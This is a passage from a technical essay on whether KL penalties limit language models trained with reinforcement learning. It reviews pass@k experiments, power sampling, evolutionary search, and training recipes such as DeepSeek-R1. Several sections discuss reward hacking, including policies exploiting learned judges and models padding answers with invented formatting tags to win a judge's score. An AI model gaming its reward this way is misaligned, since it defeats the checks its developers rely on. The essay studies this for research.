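|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the base model was already slightly ahead of the trained model on the olympiad-style test with 256 attempts per problem. The trained model was still ahead on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the base model overtook it only as training continued. In the paper's comparison of six algorithms, the models trained with each of the six beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three of them narrowly beat it on the olympiad-style test.

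A KL penalty can't explain these limits, because the training runs didn't use one. After 450 steps, the model solved only 42.5% of the training problems on one attempt, even though a checker had graded every answer during training. The base model could solve 67.2% of those problems within 256 attempts. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for success, the optimal policy under a KL penalty would solve a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts about 99% of the time. So the training algorithm achieved far less than a moderate KL penalty would have allowed.

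In a separate run, Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. The model did about as well as without the penalty when given one attempt, but much worse when given 128. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a weak penalty doesn't reliably preserve a model's less common solutions.

### Problems the base model never solved

The main counterexample is ProRL, a method that trains a model on rewards for unusually long. Its developers say this expands what the model can solve. ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared its models with the one they were trained from, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions. The divergence in these tests is therefore from a model taught by another AI rather than from a model of human behaviour.

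Of 3,404 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once. Two runs of the same model would also differ on problems it rarely solves, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

The first version of the ProRL model gained more on puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. The last column gives, with 95% confidence, the least divergence needed to always solve a problem that the starting model failed on every attempt.

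| Puzzle | Attempts per problem | Starting model solved | ProRL solved | Least divergence for unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 8,192 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 4,096 | 90% | 100% | 7.2 nats |
| Transforming a row of digits | 2,048 | 57% | 68% | 6.5 nats |
| Boxnet, with answers as structured lists | 16,384 | 35% | 49% | 8.6 nats |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% | 5.8 nats |

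The starting model solved none of the dice puzzles in four attempts but all of them in 8,192, so results from a few attempts can be misleading. Judging by its results at small numbers of attempts, it seems to have succeeded on graph colouring about once in 300 attempts, while ProRL succeeded 88% of the time. That improvement requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats on average.

Boxnet provides the best evidence that ProRL moved beyond its starting model. On at least 14% of the boxnet problems, ProRL found an answer where the starting model failed in all 16,384 attempts. But ProRL solved only 10% of the boxnet problems on its first attempt, which means many of these successes were rare for it too. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000, the problem would probably change from unsolved to solved in this test. That increase requires a KL divergence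 of at least 0.002 nats, compared with at least 9.9 nats to solve the problem every time.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have improved on puzzles because training made it better at combining steps it could already do separately, or better at writing answers in the required format. ProRL was trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles, so the second explanation is hard to rule out even with the more lenient checking rules.

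Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal penalised policy can't do worse than the reference at any number of attempts, because it never makes a correct answer less likely. If a trained model can no longer solve problems that the reference could, real training has therefore failed to reach that ideal. In another experiment, they trained the same base model either on worked solutions or on rewards. On Minerva, the model trained on rewards solved 41% of problems in one attempt, compared with 36% for the model trained on worked solutions. With 256 attempts, it solved 55%, compared with 67% for the model trained on worked solutions and 63% for the base model.

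### Why training loses solutions

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Reward training typically samples only eight or so answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably around 1 in 8, and 256 attempts would already solve the problem almost every time. Making success certain takes another 2.1 nats and improves the first-attempt score, but can't improve pass@256. Meanwhile, the model's answers become less varied, and it may lose rare solutions to other problems.

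In their main run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the same competition problems. By the end, 64% of the training effort went to problems the model already got right at least seven times out of eight. Between the fifth and the last pass, its average first-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable ones were no longer solved.

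They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. With no correct answers to reinforce, this training can only make wrong answers less likely, yet it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The result counts against the view that reward training can only narrow what a model can solve. But a problem with eight failures can still have a success rate as high as 31%, so the training problems may not have been far out of reach. And a problem that goes from unsolved to solved in 256 attempts may have needed very little divergence from the base model.

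*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws a similar distinction between preserving rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones. It proposes a training method that preserves a model's ability to solve problems near the limit of what the base model can solve, and finds that most of the method's advantage comes from not losing that ability. Its discussion concludes that expanding the range of problems a model can solve still needs something else, such as a stronger teacher, search or tools.

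A model can also learn to solve long problems without ever having sampled a solution to one. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer, and training on solvable problems can enable a model to complete longer chains. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It gets all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, so a model that always solved the problem would have to diverge from the original by 10.2 nats. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time. The divergence is then only 0.33 nats per step, or 6.7 nats in all, even though the model may seem to have gained a new ability.

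Much of this dispute is about where to draw a line on a continuous scale. Most of the results on both sides concern problems that a base model solves between once in ten attempts and once in several thousand, a range of about 2 to 9 nats. None of the experiments shows that a KL penalty would stop a model at human level, and none shows a trained language model reliably producing something that its starting model would produce once in 10²⁰ attempts.

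### Better answers without training

Sampling differently from a base model can produce some of the gain from reward training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescale the results. If one answer was twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely. Their method, power sampling, doesn't need training or a checker.

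Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probability separately. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 40% of the time and then always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with B and splits evenly between two endings. The answer starting with A is the most likely of the three complete answers, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. Power sampling produces it 61% of the time, but the equivalent low temperature produces it only 16% of the time because B is the more likely first token.

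Nobody can calculate the rescaled probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program compares the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep. It repeats the rewrite and comparison ten times before starting the next block. For typical answers, this method uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

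The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B. The GRPO model was trained on competition mathematics, so only the first column matches its training.

| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
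| Training with GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature gives two thirds of the improvement that training gives, and power sampling gives 87% of it. Power sampling also keeps more variety, since its pass@k stays above the trained model's for every k greater than 1 and ends level with the base model's. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling scored 73% on the programming problems and the trained version scored 13%. This larger gap is partly due to training, which lowered the model's score from 21%.

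Power sampling leaves the network unchanged but alters the probabilities of its answers, so there is still a KL divergence from the base model. Raising the average score from 49.6% to 74.8% requires a divergence of at least 0.13 nats per problem, and reaching the trained model's 78.5% requires at least 0.18. The true figures are probably much higher. For example, if at 50 places in an answer sharpening makes the model always use a phrasing it would otherwise use half the time, the divergence rises by 35 nats without improving the mathematics.

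Power sampling works because this model's more likely answers are more often correct. It removes noise, like the low-temperature sampling that helped small chess models beat the players they learned from. It doesn't help find a brilliant answer that the model rarely gives, because an answer 1,000 times less likely than the usual one becomes a trillion times less likely. To find such an answer, a developer needs some way to recognise it.

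### Discovery with a fixed model

A fixed language model paired with a checker has produced better results than people had found. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, uses a language model to write short programs and scores what they produce. It was applied to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that fit in a grid with three positions per dimension without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. It drew on the order of a million samples from a model that received no further training for the task.

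AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on longer programs and can get results from thousands of samples. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of a method from 1969 requires.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop with two main parts, a language model that proposes changes and an evaluator that scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, an example program and the evaluator. The system then puts programs from a database into prompts, and the language model suggests changes to them. The evaluator runs the new programs, and the system adds only the best correct ones to the database for later rounds. Some versions keep several separate populations of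 programs so that one early success doesn't crowd out all other approaches. The language model itself can stay the same throughout, because selection works by changing its prompts.

Systems other than DeepMind's can also produce such results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind and reports that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

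People also contribute more than the first prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Each improvement to the prompt or the evaluator adds human knowledge, so a record is only partly due to the language model.

These records beat the best human results, at least on problems with a reliable score. They don't prove that people could never have found the same solutions, since nobody had tested a million variations of a program.

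### A model's divergence and a system's divergence

The language model in such a loop doesn't change, so its KL divergence from the original is zero on every call, but the system's output can end up extremely far from what the model would produce without selection. Each round of choosing among N samples adds at most ln N nats of divergence. If each round starts from the program chosen in the previous one, T rounds can add as much as T · ln N nats.

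Suppose the model proposes 1,000 changes in each of 100 rounds, and the evaluator keeps the best one each time. Choosing the best of 100,000 samples in a single round would add at most 11.5 nats of KL divergence. Over 100 rounds, the limit is 691 nats relative to a loop that keeps a random change each time. If each round depends on an improvement that the model proposes once in 1,000 attempts, a run without selection would make all 100 improvements once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, while with selection each improvement takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

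Like filtering and retraining in stages, this loop depends on a score that gives credit for partial progress. It works without retraining because the next round's prompt includes each success.

A KL penalty or budget on the model doesn't limit a system built around it, because KL divergence compares the trained model with the reference on the same prompt, however unusual that prompt has become. The same is true when the model uses a tool. If it passes a long multiplication to a calculator, the exact answer enters the conversation without adding any divergence, because the model didn't write it. Developers who want superhuman results on problems with good scoring rules may not need to move the model away from its human prior.

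### Many copies at human level

Running many copies of a model is another way to outperform people without any KL divergence, since every copy can behave exactly like the human prior. Once a model can do a job about as well as a person, a developer can run as many copies as the hardware allows. A thousand copies that each work ten times as fast as a person, day and night, do as much in a day as 30,000 people working eight hours each. On work that divides into many separate parts, such as testing software or searching a large literature, the copies would together far outperform any human team.

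The copies also give the developer more attempts at a hard problem, but ten times as many copies extend the search by only 2.3 nats. On the boxnet puzzles, doubling the attempts from 8,192 to 16,384 raised the starting model's score only from 33% to 35%. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, whereas a large group of people may include someone with unusual training who finds the answer.

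The number of attempts needed depends mostly on whether someone can check progress along the way. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of producing each one when needed. The chance of producing the whole proof in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰, or 46 nats. If a checker can confirm each idea separately, copies of the model need about 1,000 attempts in total. If the proof instead depends on a single idea with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, and nothing short of that idea counts as progress, a million copies each making one attempt per second would need about three million years.

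## Training language models with, without and beyond the penalty

Most developers want a good answer on the first attempt, so they train the model to give one instead of sampling thousands of answers and keeping the best. Researchers have run this training with a KL penalty, without one, and with several substitutes. The results depend heavily on whether the reward comes from a learned judge or from a reliable checker.

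### How far a learned judge can be trusted

The early measurements used learned judges. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). We should expect this for small changes, because doubling a small change in the policy doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL.

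That reward was the judge's own score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI compared such scores with true quality. They let one large reward model stand in for human raters and trained smaller judges on its ratings. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the small judge's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score rose above its starting value by about

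d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and between judges. Best-of-n reached about 10 nats in these experiments, and reinforcement learning needed much more KL for the same gain. By the first formula, the gain disappears at four times the KL of the peak. By the second, it disappears at about 7.4 times. If quality under reinforcement learning peaked at 10 nats, a policy at 74 nats would be no better than the one it started from.

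Later theoretical work showed that the square-root rule is an upper bound for light-tailed rewards, and then gave an exact formula for the best penalised policy. Later experiments showed that true quality at a given KL depends on the training method, so the curves from 2022 describe particular ways of training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-judge design on summaries of Reddit posts. One training method gave the policy a higher true score at the same KL than any fixed penalty they tried.

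The penalty clearly helped when the judge was weak. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, beat the reference answers 26% of the time before training, 44% after training without a penalty and 53% after training with one. The two smaller models gained at most 1.1 percentage points without a penalty, but 4 and 7 points with one.

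A second experiment trained the models on GSM8K's school maths problems and changed only how their answers were scored. In one version a program checked the final answer, and in the other a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compared the answer with the correct one and scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with β = 0.05 for the penalised runs.

| Model | Source of reward | Before training | With KL penalty | Without penalty |
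|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Program | 3.0 | 44.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Program | 37.5 | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Language model | 3.0 | 24.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Language model | 37.5 | 55.5 | 1.9 |

When the program scored the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. When the language model was the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty ended up far worse than before training. Models trained this way learned to fill their answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge rewarded.

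These experiments can't show whether a KL penalty holds performance near human level, because weakening the penalty exposes the judge's mistakes before it reveals any superhuman skill.

### What the penalty does when a checker gives the reward

A reliable checker removes most of this problem and allows a fairer test of the ceiling claim. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics for 700 steps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They compared training with no penalty, with a KL penalty (β = 0.04), and with a modified penalty of their own.

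They also tested whether training damaged other abilities. TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as health and law, many of which have popular but false answers. SelfAware contains questions that have no known answer, and the score here is the percentage that the model identifies as such. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so an error of 0.21 means a gap of 21 percentage points. To measure confidence, the researchers had the model answer each question ten times and counted how many answers agreed with the most common one.

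The table gives their results for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The two mathematics scores allow four attempts per problem.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 79.1 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0 | 85.4 | 35.0 | 24.9 | 0.210 |
| KL penalty | 51.0 | 81.8 | 48.0 | 35.1 | 0.125 |
| Modified penalty | 60.0 | 86.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 0.132 |

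The KL penalty halved the improvement on MATH but prevented nearly all the damage elsewhere. The pattern was similar with two other training algorithms and with a 7-billion-parameter model. Across all six combinations of algorithm and model, the penalised model's gain on MATH was between 46% and 64% of the unpenalised model's.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the way reward training assigns credit. The checker grades only the final answer, and training applies that grade to every token. Training therefore reinforces faulty steps that happen to lead to a correct answer, and discourages all the sound steps that come before a small slip at the end. To separate these effects, they trained some models only on correct answers and others only on wrong ones. Training on wrong answers lowered the MATH score from 41% to 29% without the KL penalty, but only to 40% with it. Training on correct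 answers raised the score to 50% without the penalty and 45% with it.

The result for wrong answers seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which training on problems with eight wrong answers raised pass@256. But that experiment used only problems the model usually failed, whereas Li and colleagues also penalised occasional mistakes on problems the model could often solve, where most of the steps in a wrong answer may have been sound.

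The advantage of training without a penalty may also fade. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that handles images and text, with and without the penalty. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the unpenalised model learned faster and led for most of the run, but its score later started to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model also did better throughout on general tasks outside mathematics, and its scores fluctuated less.

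In the paper's table of results, the model trained without the penalty still scores higher on MathVista, at 64.1% compared with 60.5% for the model trained with it, from a starting score of 57.8%. These are probably each run's best results, because the table lists 66.1% for another version, which Hong and colleagues report elsewhere as that version's peak. If so, a developer who kept the best version from each run would prefer the one trained without the penalty, at least for mathematics, though a developer who trained for much longer might not.

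### Why the comparisons disagree

The strength of the penalty varies widely between experiments. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.001, a fortieth of the value in CARE-RFT. With a simple reward for correct answers, 500 steps of GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 53% to 69%. Its score on competition problems from the AIME, which were not in the training data, rose from 20% to 30%. These runs were not compared with any without the penalty, so they don't measure its effect, but they show that large gains are possible with a penalty. At the same β, a run by Yue and colleagues did about as well on the first attempt as one without a penalty.

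Even a KL penalty with β = 0.04 looks weak in theory. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the original model's odds of success by exp(2/0.04), or about 5 × 10²¹. It would almost always solve a problem that the original model solved once in a million attempts. The penalised models in CARE-RFT fell far short of this, so their lower scores are poor evidence that the penalty itself caps performance.

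One likely reason is that real networks diverge from the reference model in ways that don't make their answers more correct. An ideal policy would raise the probability of correct answers and change nothing else, but a network that becomes better at mathematics also changes its wording, layout and habits. If a 500-token answer diverges by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the total is 50 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty is then 2 units of reward, which equals the difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. At β = 0.001, it is only 0.05. Another likely reason is that the penalty slows learning, so that training stops at 700 steps, well before the model reaches its best performance. Training for longer and recording each policy's total KL would help to separate the two explanations.

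The penalty's effect also depends on where the model starts. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a program checking the answers, the penalty held back the model that started at 3% more than the one that started at 37.5%. They reused the β of 0.05 from their work with learned judges without tuning it for mathematics. A value that keeps a policy from fooling a learned judge may be stronger than necessary with a program, which is much harder to fool.

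Two penalties with the same β can also have different effects because of how the software calculates them. A developer can subtract the KL from the reward, so that the training signal for each token includes the divergence that follows it. Or the developer can add the KL to the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly, as Ackermann and colleagues did. The penalty on each token then reflects only that token's own divergence. The two methods therefore create different incentives for a policy that has to make one strange choice to reach a familiar and successful continuation.

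The formula for estimating KL matters even more. Training software usually estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and one common estimate is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The average of this estimate equals the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), because r averages 1 over the policy's tokens. But training uses the slope of the estimate. When the software adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, the average slope is that of the opposite divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π).

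As in the search programs for chess and Go, a penalty based on the opposite divergence hardly depends on how unlikely a new choice was under the reference, so a training run with this penalty is a weak test of whether the usual KL penalty blocks rare, brilliant answers. If the software instead differentiates the plain log-ratio, ln(1/r), the average gradient is zero and the penalty has no systematic effect.

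### Bounded and reweighted penalties

Several researchers have tried to keep the benefits of the penalty while making it less of an obstacle to unfamiliar solutions. Li and colleagues' modified penalty, known as skew KL, measures the policy's divergence from a mixture of itself and the reference:

average over the policy's tokens of ln( π / (απ + (1 − α)π₀) ).

With α = 0.8, the mixture is 80% policy and 20% reference. It gives every token at least 0.8 times the policy's probability, so the divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats per token. Under the ordinary penalty, always choosing a token with a reference probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats. Ten such choices add 138 nats under the ordinary penalty and at most 2.2 under the modified one.

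The modified penalty removes the main obstacle that KL poses to superhuman behaviour, and on MATH it recovered nearly all of the lost improvement. TruthfulQA scores and calibration stayed close to their levels before training. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the penalty weighing lightly on increases in a token's probability but heavily on decreases.

A simpler explanation is also possible. For small changes, the modified divergence is about (1 − α)² times the ordinary one, or 25 times smaller at α = 0.8. Li and colleagues kept β at 0.04 for both, so they may have been comparing a fairly strong penalty with a very weak one. The natural control would be an ordinary KL penalty with β near 0.0016. If it did just as well, developers could get most of the benefit by lowering β, without a new kind of penalty. Either way, the experiment suggests that a weak pull towards the reference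 is enough to preserve much of the model's knowledge.

Hong and colleagues kept ordinary KL but varied its strength from one problem to another. For each problem, the policy writes eight answers, and d is the fraction that are wrong. The penalty on a correct answer is then multiplied by

1 − exp(e·(d − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. If only one answer in eight is correct, it receives 29% of the usual penalty. If seven are correct, each receives 91%. Wrong answers always receive the full penalty.

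The penalty is therefore weakest on problems the policy rarely solves, where it needs the most KL to succeed reliably. This version reached 66.1% on MathVista, against 64.1% with no penalty and 60.5% with the standard one. The advantage depended on the formula, since a version whose penalty falls linearly as d rises peaked at 63.5%, slightly below the run with no penalty. Differences of two or three points between single runs are weak evidence about which formula is best, but they suggest that a suitable penalty needn't lower performance.

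### Avoiding mistakes without staying nearby

Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep the judge reliable without limiting how far the policy moves from the reference. They argue that policies often exploit a judge at sharp peaks, where a tiny change to an answer causes a large change in its score. Nearly identical answers should usually have similar true quality, so a judge that gives them very different scores is probably wrong about at least one.

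Their method, gradient regularization, steers training away from such peaks. The gradient is the direction and rate at which changing the network's parameters would improve its reward. The software calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and calculates it again. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how to make the gradient smaller, and training uses this estimate while also trying to increase the reward. The policy then tends to settle where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the reward. The method doesn't use the original model's behaviour.

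In the instruction-following experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model won 59% of comparisons with this method, compared with 53% with a KL penalty. On school mathematics with a language model as judge, the two models reached 41% and 68% with the method, compared with 24% and 56% with the KL penalty. Even when a program checked the answers, the smaller model reached 56% with the method, compared with 52% without either restraint.

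On harder mathematics, gradient regularization also preserved progress on question types that a model initially solved less than 20% of the time. After 250 steps, accuracy on these questions had risen from 12% to about 15% both with and without regularization. By step 1,000, accuracy had slipped to 14% without regularization but reached 16% with it.

The theory behind the method assumes that answers vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, which isn't true of text. The method could also lead a policy to a broad region of answers that the judge consistently overrates. None of the models tested had more than 3 billion parameters. If the method works as well on larger models, developers who keep a KL penalty only because they distrust their judge will have less reason to keep it.

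### Moving the reference

A developer can also keep the KL penalty and regularly change what it measures distance from. With a reference reset, training proceeds in stages:

1. The policy starts as a copy of the original model, which is also the first reference.
2. Training raises the reward while penalising divergence from that reference.
3. After a set number of steps, the software saves a copy of the current policy and makes it the new reference. The penalty falls to zero.
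4. Training continues from there, and the software repeats the reset at the end of each stage.

Each stage keeps the policy close to its own reference, but over many stages the policy can move far from the original model. Suppose scores are normally distributed and each stage raises the average score by two standard deviations. This takes the policy 2 nats from its latest reference, and the penalty measures only that distance. After ten stages the average has risen by 20 standard deviations and the policy is 200 nats from the original model, because the total divergence grows with the square of the number of stages.

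For a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal policy stops moving away from the original model once it almost always succeeds. Its distance from that model can't exceed ln(1/p), where p is the original model's chance of success. Real training can drift further, because the new reference includes any pointless changes from the previous stage, and the penalty no longer discourages them.

ProRL, which solved some puzzles its starting model had never solved, introduced resets of the reference model to keep the penalty from dominating the reward. If resets did only that, a weaker penalty should work just as well, since k stages at strength β have the same best policy as one stage at β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with the Reddit summaries, resetting the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often each policy beat the human-written summary, according to the large reward model used in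 place of human judges.

| Model | Before reward training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, none of the fixed penalties tried, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the resets. Another test kept the original reference but weakened the penalty in steps, dividing β by two in the second stage, by three in the third and so on. This schedule has the same best policy as resets at every stage, but it performed worse than resets, though better than a constant penalty.

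The two methods earned similar scores from the judge they trained against, so the difference was in true quality. In each stage of the reset runs, the judge's score rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued, the judge became more accurate about the policy's current answers, and the next stage started from that better position. A weakened penalty lets the policy move just as far from the original model, but it still pulls the policy back towards that model rather than keeping it in the region where the judge has become reliable.

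Resets didn't always help. They made no real difference to the largest Qwen model in the summarisation test. In the instruction-following experiment, they scored within a point of the ordinary penalty for the two smaller models. For the largest model, they won 49% of comparisons, while the penalty won 53%. Resets also need many more training steps.

After the first reset, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model. A developer can therefore report a small KL penalty throughout training even if the final system is hundreds of nats from any model of human behaviour.

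### Staying close without a penalty

Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily send a policy far from its starting point. Lambert shows a training run of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, that started from the base version and used a verifiable reward with β = 0. Over about a million practice answers, the reward climbed steadily, while the KL from the reference rose at first and then fluctuated without continuing to grow.

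Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. A new task usually has many high-reward solutions, some much closer to the model's existing behaviour than others. The paper finds that reinforcement learning tends towards the close ones because it learns from the model's own answers. If the model solves a problem in a familiar way one time in ten and in a strange way one time in a million, nearly all the successes that training reinforces will be familiar.

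An idealised case shows why this resembles training with a penalty. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every output by exp(ηR), where R is the output's reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t updates, the policy is the original model multiplied by exp(ηtR) and rescaled. This is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηt), although the training used no penalty. Training for longer therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy approaches the filtered model as training continues, which is the closest policy to the original model that always succeeds.

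Supervised training on someone else's solutions lacks this tendency. Suppose a model already solves a problem one time in ten in its own way, but has only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of writing a particular expert's solution. Learning to reproduce the expert's solution requires a KL divergence of 46 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for making its own approach reliable. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, learning from the model's own answers explained the whole difference in forgetting between the two kinds of training, and punishing wrong answers had no visible effect.

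Lambert describes a related experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on navigating real streets. They trained a model on instructions such as "north" and "east", then tested it on "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new instructions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training reduced it from 80.8% to 1.3%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that KL measured on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, with a curve based on it accounting for 96% of the variation in performance lost on older tasks. But they measured KL in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which can stay low even if the policy gives some answers that the original would almost never produce. So the finding is better evidence that a policy with low KL keeps its old abilities than that it gains no new ones.

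The natural tendency to stay close can also fail over long tasks. Lambert worked on TMax, a system trained to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and its training became unstable once the model took more than about ten turns. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team left it out. In such tasks, the more pressing problem is often that the software generating the answers and the software learning from them assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

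Removing the penalty also doesn't fix a shortage of correct answers. Training can't reinforce a solution the model never produces, whatever the value of β.

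## What developers do with the penalty

Developers who publish their training recipes have mostly weakened or removed the KL penalty for mathematics and code, where a checker can grade the answers. They are more likely to keep it when the reward comes from a learned judge. Even then, the reference model has often already learned from other AI systems, so a penalty in the recipe is weak evidence that the final model stays close to human behaviour.

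### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company trained GPT-3 on answers written by people, then trained it further using rewards from a learned judge. A KL penalty with β = 0.02 kept the model close to the version trained on the written answers. That reference was close to a human prior, because people had written nearly all of its training text. The standard reason for the penalty, still given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained only on the judge's score may exploit the judge's errors.

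InstructGPT's software subtracted the penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers tended to lose more reward. If each token adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence, a 300-token answer reaches 15 nats and loses 0.3 units of reward at β = 0.02. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning reaches 500 nats and loses 10 units, far more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer could offset. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek points out that this method may stop answers from growing longer. DeepSeek instead adds the penalty to the loss, so the policy isn't penalized just for lengthening an answer.

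DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. It rewarded only correct final answers and proper formatting. Over 10,400 steps, the model's reasoning grew much longer, which helped raise its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. That gain requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least 0.96 nats per problem on average, and the actual divergence is probably far higher.

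DeepSeek skipped the worked solutions because it expected human patterns of reasoning to hold the model back. Its report says that models trained to copy human thinking are "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". This applies the ceiling claim to imitation instead of the KL penalty. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since small chess models have beaten every player in their training data.

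DeepSeek still used a KL penalty for R1-Zero, but it was very weak. At β = 0.001, one unit of reward offsets a divergence of 1,000 nats. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of 16 answers, so when only one answer is correct, the gap between right and wrong grows from 1 to about 4. The software estimated the divergence with r − 1 − ln r, whose average slope hardly depends on how unlikely a new choice was under the reference model. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy to balance exploration against stability. R1-Zero shows that a model can outperform the average competitor when trained with a nominal KL penalty, but it doesn't test a penalty strong enough to keep a policy near human text.

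### Scores, computing cost and stability

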